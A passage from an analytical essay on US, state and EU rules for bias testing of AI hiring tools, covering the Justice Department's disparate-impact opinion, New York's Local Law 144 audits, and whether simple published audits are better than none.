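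The Office of Legal Counsel would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. An employer would only need to show that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose, and the Office would presume that aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores are related to the job. Applicants would have to prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and that their alternative works equally well at no greater cost. The Office also objects to the Guidelines' rules on validation, which list up to 34 "essential" items for documenting a single study.

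In a footnote in the opinion, the Office concludes that the Guidelines bring race into the evaluation of almost every practice. The Guidelines require validation only if a practice has an adverse impact, but an employer often can't know whether it does without comparing groups, and nearly every practice affects some group more than another. Elsewhere the Office argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On that view, measuring a gap between groups is less risky than changing a practice to close it, and a vendor that adjusts its models until every group passes at a similar rate, as pymetrics did, might be breaking the law.

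Group-level testing can still be useful in court under the opinion. The Office accepts statistics as one kind of evidence that an employer discriminated on purpose. Its stricter requirements for applicants would also call for better evaluations, because a pooled impact ratio can't show that one tool caused a gap at one employer or that another tool would have worked as well.

Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarises a reply that a group of former EEOC officials and practitioners published on 1 July. They point out that since 1964 Title VII has also banned practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities, wording that does not mention motive. They criticise the Office for relying on Justice Scalia's opinion in the New Haven case, which no other justice joined. They also argue that the Office offers no evidence that the usual reading of the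 law pressures employers into race-based decisions. They call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that lead employers to check automated hiring systems.

The reply is stronger on the statute than on the pressure. The Office proposes that "business necessity" means only that a practice is convenient or helpful, but the phrase is hard to read that way. Still, New Haven did discard a test because of its racial results, so the risk is real, though one case cannot show how common it is. The courts will have to decide, and the law firm Husch Blackwell notes that the opinion does not bind them and that rejected applicants can still sue. An employer would therefore be unwise to rely on the claim in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* that businesses can use such tests "without fear of violating Title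 VII" simply because the results differ between groups.

The EEOC has begun to withdraw its older guidance, but the latest reports do not show that it has rescinded the Uniform Guidelines. On 30 June it withdrew separate guidance on affirmative action. According to the National Law Review, the government's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind parts of the Guidelines from January 2027. The EEOC says that rescission would not affect how other agencies apply the Guidelines. The federal personnel office already removed references to them from its own hiring rules on 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM removes Uniform Guidelines references from federal hiring regulations*, but federal agencies must still use job-related selection methods.

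Rescission would not cancel New York's audits, because the city's rules contain their own definition of the impact ratio. Ending federal workforce reports could cause more trouble, because Local Law 144 takes the racial and ethnic groups that auditors must compare from the categories large employers must use when they report the make-up of their workforce to the EEOC. The government moved to end those reports in July (ABC News, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*, 2026), and the commission voted 2–1 to do so in December (NPR, *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule*, 2026). An employer might now argue that no category is "required to be reported" and that the audit has nothing to cover. The city could prevent this by listing the groups in its own rules.

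### Testing duties in other places

California's Civil Rights Council adopted employment regulations, in force since October 2025, that make anti-bias testing relevant evidence when someone sues, although California does not require employers to test their tools. A court can consider how good, how recent and how broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded, or that there was no testing at all. The regulations cover all the characteristics in the state's employment discrimination law, including age and disability.

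This approach gives employers credit for details that New York ignores. An employer who tested its own applicants at its own threshold, and fixed what it found, would have a better defence than one who bought a pooled audit. Its weakness is that the public usually sees nothing unless somebody sues. Testing also carries a risk for the employer, since a record of a large gap that it did not address could help the other side.

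Illinois's amended Human Rights Act, in effect since January 2026, focuses on results. It bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and requires employers to notify people (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). An employer may need to test its tools to know whether it is complying, but must work out for itself how to do so.

A 2024 Colorado law would have required companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to complete an annual impact assessment describing the system's purpose, its data, any foreseeable risk of discrimination and the steps taken to reduce that risk. The state repealed this requirement in 2026. The assessments might have made some companies look for problems, but the law did not require any comparison between groups. A company could have complied with what was essentially a general review, and only the attorney general's office would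 have had a right to read it.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, such as many hiring tools, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system is meant for and suit the place and setting where it will operate. The Act also requires developers to keep technical documentation that includes signed and dated test reports and the metrics they used to look for discriminatory effects.

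These duties come closer than New York's to requiring tests of a system for its intended use, and they cover many more characteristics. But Article 10 doesn't specify a metric or limit the gap between groups. The developer of a hiring tool normally checks its own compliance and shows the test reports to regulators, not to applicants. A developer could meet the data requirements in good faith and still sell a tool that selects some groups at lower rates than others at a particular employer. Lawmakers have postponed Article 10 until December 2027 for most high-risk uses, but Article 4a, which lets companies process sensitive data to look for bias, already applies.

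### Is a simple audit better than none?

The best argument for New York's Local Law 144 is that companies disclosed little without it. In 2019 Raghavan and colleagues found almost no group-level results on the websites of 18 vendors. ORCAA's 2020 report on HireVue contained no pass rates for any real assessment. Under the law, employers that use HireVue's tools have posted tables showing the number of applicants, selection rate and impact ratio for each group. Gerchick and colleagues could make precise criticisms of the audits because the law had forced companies to publish numbers.

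Selection rates are also simple enough that small companies can afford to calculate them and readers can check the division. A law that required equal error rates, calibration and an analysis of causes would be more informative in principle, but many employers could not supply the data, and regulators who struggled to review 32 companies' impact ratios would find these measures harder to review.

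The lack of a pass mark is defensible. If all 23 ratios had to reach 0.8, many fair tools would fail by chance, and vendors would have a strong reason to keep trying models until one passed. A pass mark would also strengthen the Justice Department's argument about pressure on employers. Publishing the figures and leaving courts to decide what they prove avoids these problems.

Requiring publication works only if people understand that a published audit doesn't necessarily show the software is fair. When the law took effect, news reports said that companies would have to prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". An applicant who believed that could take a page of random test scores as a guarantee. An employer could also buy the cheapest audit that satisfies the city and look no further. Without the law, it might have commissioned a better audit, or at least known that it had checked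 nothing. How often this happens is unknown, so the claim that simple audits do more harm than good is plausible but has little evidence behind it.

The stronger criticism is that the law has no good reason not to require more information. Gerchick and colleagues propose that employers file every audit in a public register, keep old audits available, and state the tool's version and the source of the data. They also want auditors to report disparities across the whole range of scores and show how much missing data could change the results. They concede that even all ten of their recommendations would probably not be enough, partly because an audit of one tool does not cover the recruiters and other software used with it. Most of the changes would take employers little effort, since they or their vendors already have the version number, the threshold and the decisions about people whose group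 is unknown. Adding age and disability would be harder, because employers would have to collect that information from applicants, many of whom might not want to give it.
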